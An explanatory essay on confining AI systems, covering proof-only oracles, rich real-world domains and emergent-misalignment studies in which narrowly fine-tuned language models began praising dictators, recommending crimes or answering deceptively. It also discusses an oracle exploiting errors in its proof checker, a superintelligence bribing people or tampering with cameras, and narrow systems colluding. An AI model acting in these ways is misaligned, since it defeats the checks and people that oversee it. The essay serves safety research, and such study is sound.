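An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Yudkowsky has discussed an extreme version that only proves theorems. People choose a statement in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The oracle produces a proof, and a simple program checks it and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Nobody reads the proof, and thermite then destroys the checker. If the checker works, an oracle with bad goals cannot get a 1 for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, so all it can do is withhold a proof.

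Yudkowsky thought this arrangement might be safe but almost useless for protecting the world from other AI systems. Alignment researchers seldom have an exact statement that they need proved, because most of their work consists of finding the right statement. An oracle that suggested statements would be more helpful, but it would also have far more ways to influence what people build. Yudkowsky imagined asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. An AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis, and it is hard to see how the answer makes AI systems easier to align.

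*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes a more useful version of this oracle. An AI system would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and people could check the proof without trusting the system. The difficulty is that someone must first describe the relevant part of the world formally and define "safe" within that description. If the formal description of a kitchen is incomplete, for example, even a valid proof guarantees little about what is safe in the real one.

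### Bribing the opponent with candy

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can neither search all of its best strategies nor use its known rules to set firm limits on what might happen. Chess as a formal game meets only the first condition. Nobody can examine every line of play, but the rules guarantee that a bishop stays on squares of its starting colour.

Chess between two people in a room has no such guarantees. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, move pieces while they look away, pay off the referee or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. By this standard, noughts and crosses played in the real world is richer than formal Go, although a child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly.

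The entry claims that nearly all real problems are rich in this way, because most things in the world affect many others. It proposes that if a superintelligence has more complicated options than the proof-only oracle, people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they can't foresee everything it might do. A system that seems to have a narrow job may therefore be in the real-world domain, where it can take any action that works. On this view, giving an AI a narrow job protects people only if doing so also limits its options.

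### Options that a system cannot represent

One reply is that a system may be unable to recognize or take an option that exists in the room. AlphaZero receives only board positions and produces only moves, so it can't see its opponent or offer candy, and its training never rewarded bribery. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly think that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also supports the reply, at least in the simplified environments it covers. If competence at a wide range of long-term goals requires a model of the environment, a system with no model of human society should be bad at pursuing such goals in human society.

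However, a search can find an unexpected solution without representing it. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. Some of the circuits worked as radios and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm had no concept of a radio and kept whatever scored well. It could find this solution because the researchers tested physical circuits in a laboratory. A system that learns only from a proof checker has no similar access to its physical surroundings, but it might learn to exploit an error in the checker. People can reduce this risk by using several checkers. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians did this for the Riemann hypothesis.

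The protection may also be temporary. In the experiments on mathematics and meaningless patterns, mostly methods carried over to new domains, such as looking for an invariant or finding an earlier item in a sequence, rather than facts. A system trained only on mathematics might therefore know nothing about people but learn about them quickly once someone gave it the data. Its owners would have a strong incentive to provide that data, since a system that understands its customers is worth more.

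*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends limiting a narrow agent's actions as well as its training data, so that a driving system, for example, can only drive. This could reduce the risk to an acceptable level but would not eliminate it, and several narrow systems might still collude.

### Insecure code and praise for dictators

The proposals assume that narrow training has narrow effects, but some experiments on language models have found the opposite. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the best-known one, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this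 emergent misalignment.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had set in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the important difference was the apparent intention behind the code.

Later studies found large differences between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment with little loss in coding performance.

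Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models of up to 70 billion parameters on 13 narrow datasets. For nearly every dataset they also trained a copy of each model on good answers to the same prompts, and these copies hardly changed. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the training topic, using

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

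The average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Insecure code had almost no effect on the original eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that smaller models rarely show the effect with that dataset. But other datasets did affect small models, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear overall relationship with model size.

Their dataset of wrong mathematics is the one closest to the proposals for confined systems. Training on it also had no effect on the original eight questions, but it produced a shift of 0.31 in deception, which would raise a model's rate of deceptive answers from 50% to 65.5%. Some of this may be lost accuracy rather than deception, because the judges compared the answers with correct ones. A developer who used only the original questions would have concluded that training on wrong mathematics had done no harm.

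### Characters that were there before

These experiments bear only partly on the proposals, because every model in them had already learned about people from an enormous amount of text. Narrow training may have drawn on that knowledge. To test this, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were the same, differences in the network's activity reflected the description of the speaker. Even before any harmful training, those differences lay along similar directions for four unrelated topics.

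Nadaf then removed these directions during training on bad advice. If u is a direction of length 1 and h is the network's activity, the calculation is

new activity = h − (h · u) × u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 4). Removing the directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment did not separate the broad effect from the narrow one.

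*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes evidence of a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. If emergent misalignment depends on such characters, a system trained only on formal proofs would have none to imitate. Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining data all became misaligned after narrow training, including one pretrained on filtered text. That model could still write about gender roles, so the filter had left in a good deal of text about people.

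A change in one domain can spread to others even when the training data contains no human text, and so no characters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small model on artificial sequences. Each task had two reasonable answers, such as the first or the last step in a sequence, and the team arbitrarily labelled one "misaligned". They taught the model to prefer the other answer everywhere, then reversed the preference for one task in one domain. The reversal spread to other domains. On the hardest task, the spread grew from about 7% to 15% as the "misaligned" answers' share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The model had learned both kinds of answer before the reversal, so the reversal spread a preference between them rather than a new ability. The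 experiment doesn't suggest that a mathematics system would come up with behaviour it had never learned, such as bribery.

How developers make a narrow system therefore matters. Fine-tuning a general model on mathematics does not remove what it knows about people. Another method is distillation, in which a model learns from a more general one. Askin and colleagues trained a copy of Llama, a general language model, on a misaligned teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. The copy's rate of misaligned answers about medicine and sport rose from 6.7% to 25.6%. The mathematics itself may explain part of the rise, since Qwen and Gemma also became worse at refusing harmful requests after mathematics training. The copy also began with the same general knowledge as its teacher, so a student that started from random weights would be a better test of confinement.

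### Sixty agents and some encouragement

The strongest mathematical systems of 2026 are not confined in any of these ways. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased research version of Claude. The attempt failed but produced a major result on a related problem. Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of programs. It also downloaded 54 research papers to check that the result was new. The employee who gave Claude the task is not a mathematician and mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which seem to have helped Claude overcome its doubts about the task.

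A system trained only on proofs could not have used the encouragement, but it might not have needed it, since Claude's scepticism may have come from reading about how hard famous problems are. Nobody has trained a confined system with comparable resources, so it is unknown how much mathematical ability developers would lose by leaving information about people out of the training data. Hubinger wrote in 2020 that the proposal's competitiveness would depend on how hard technical problems turned out to be for machine learning compared with language. Since then, developers have reached the best mathematical results by training on both language and mathematics, and they have little commercial reason to try mathematics alone.
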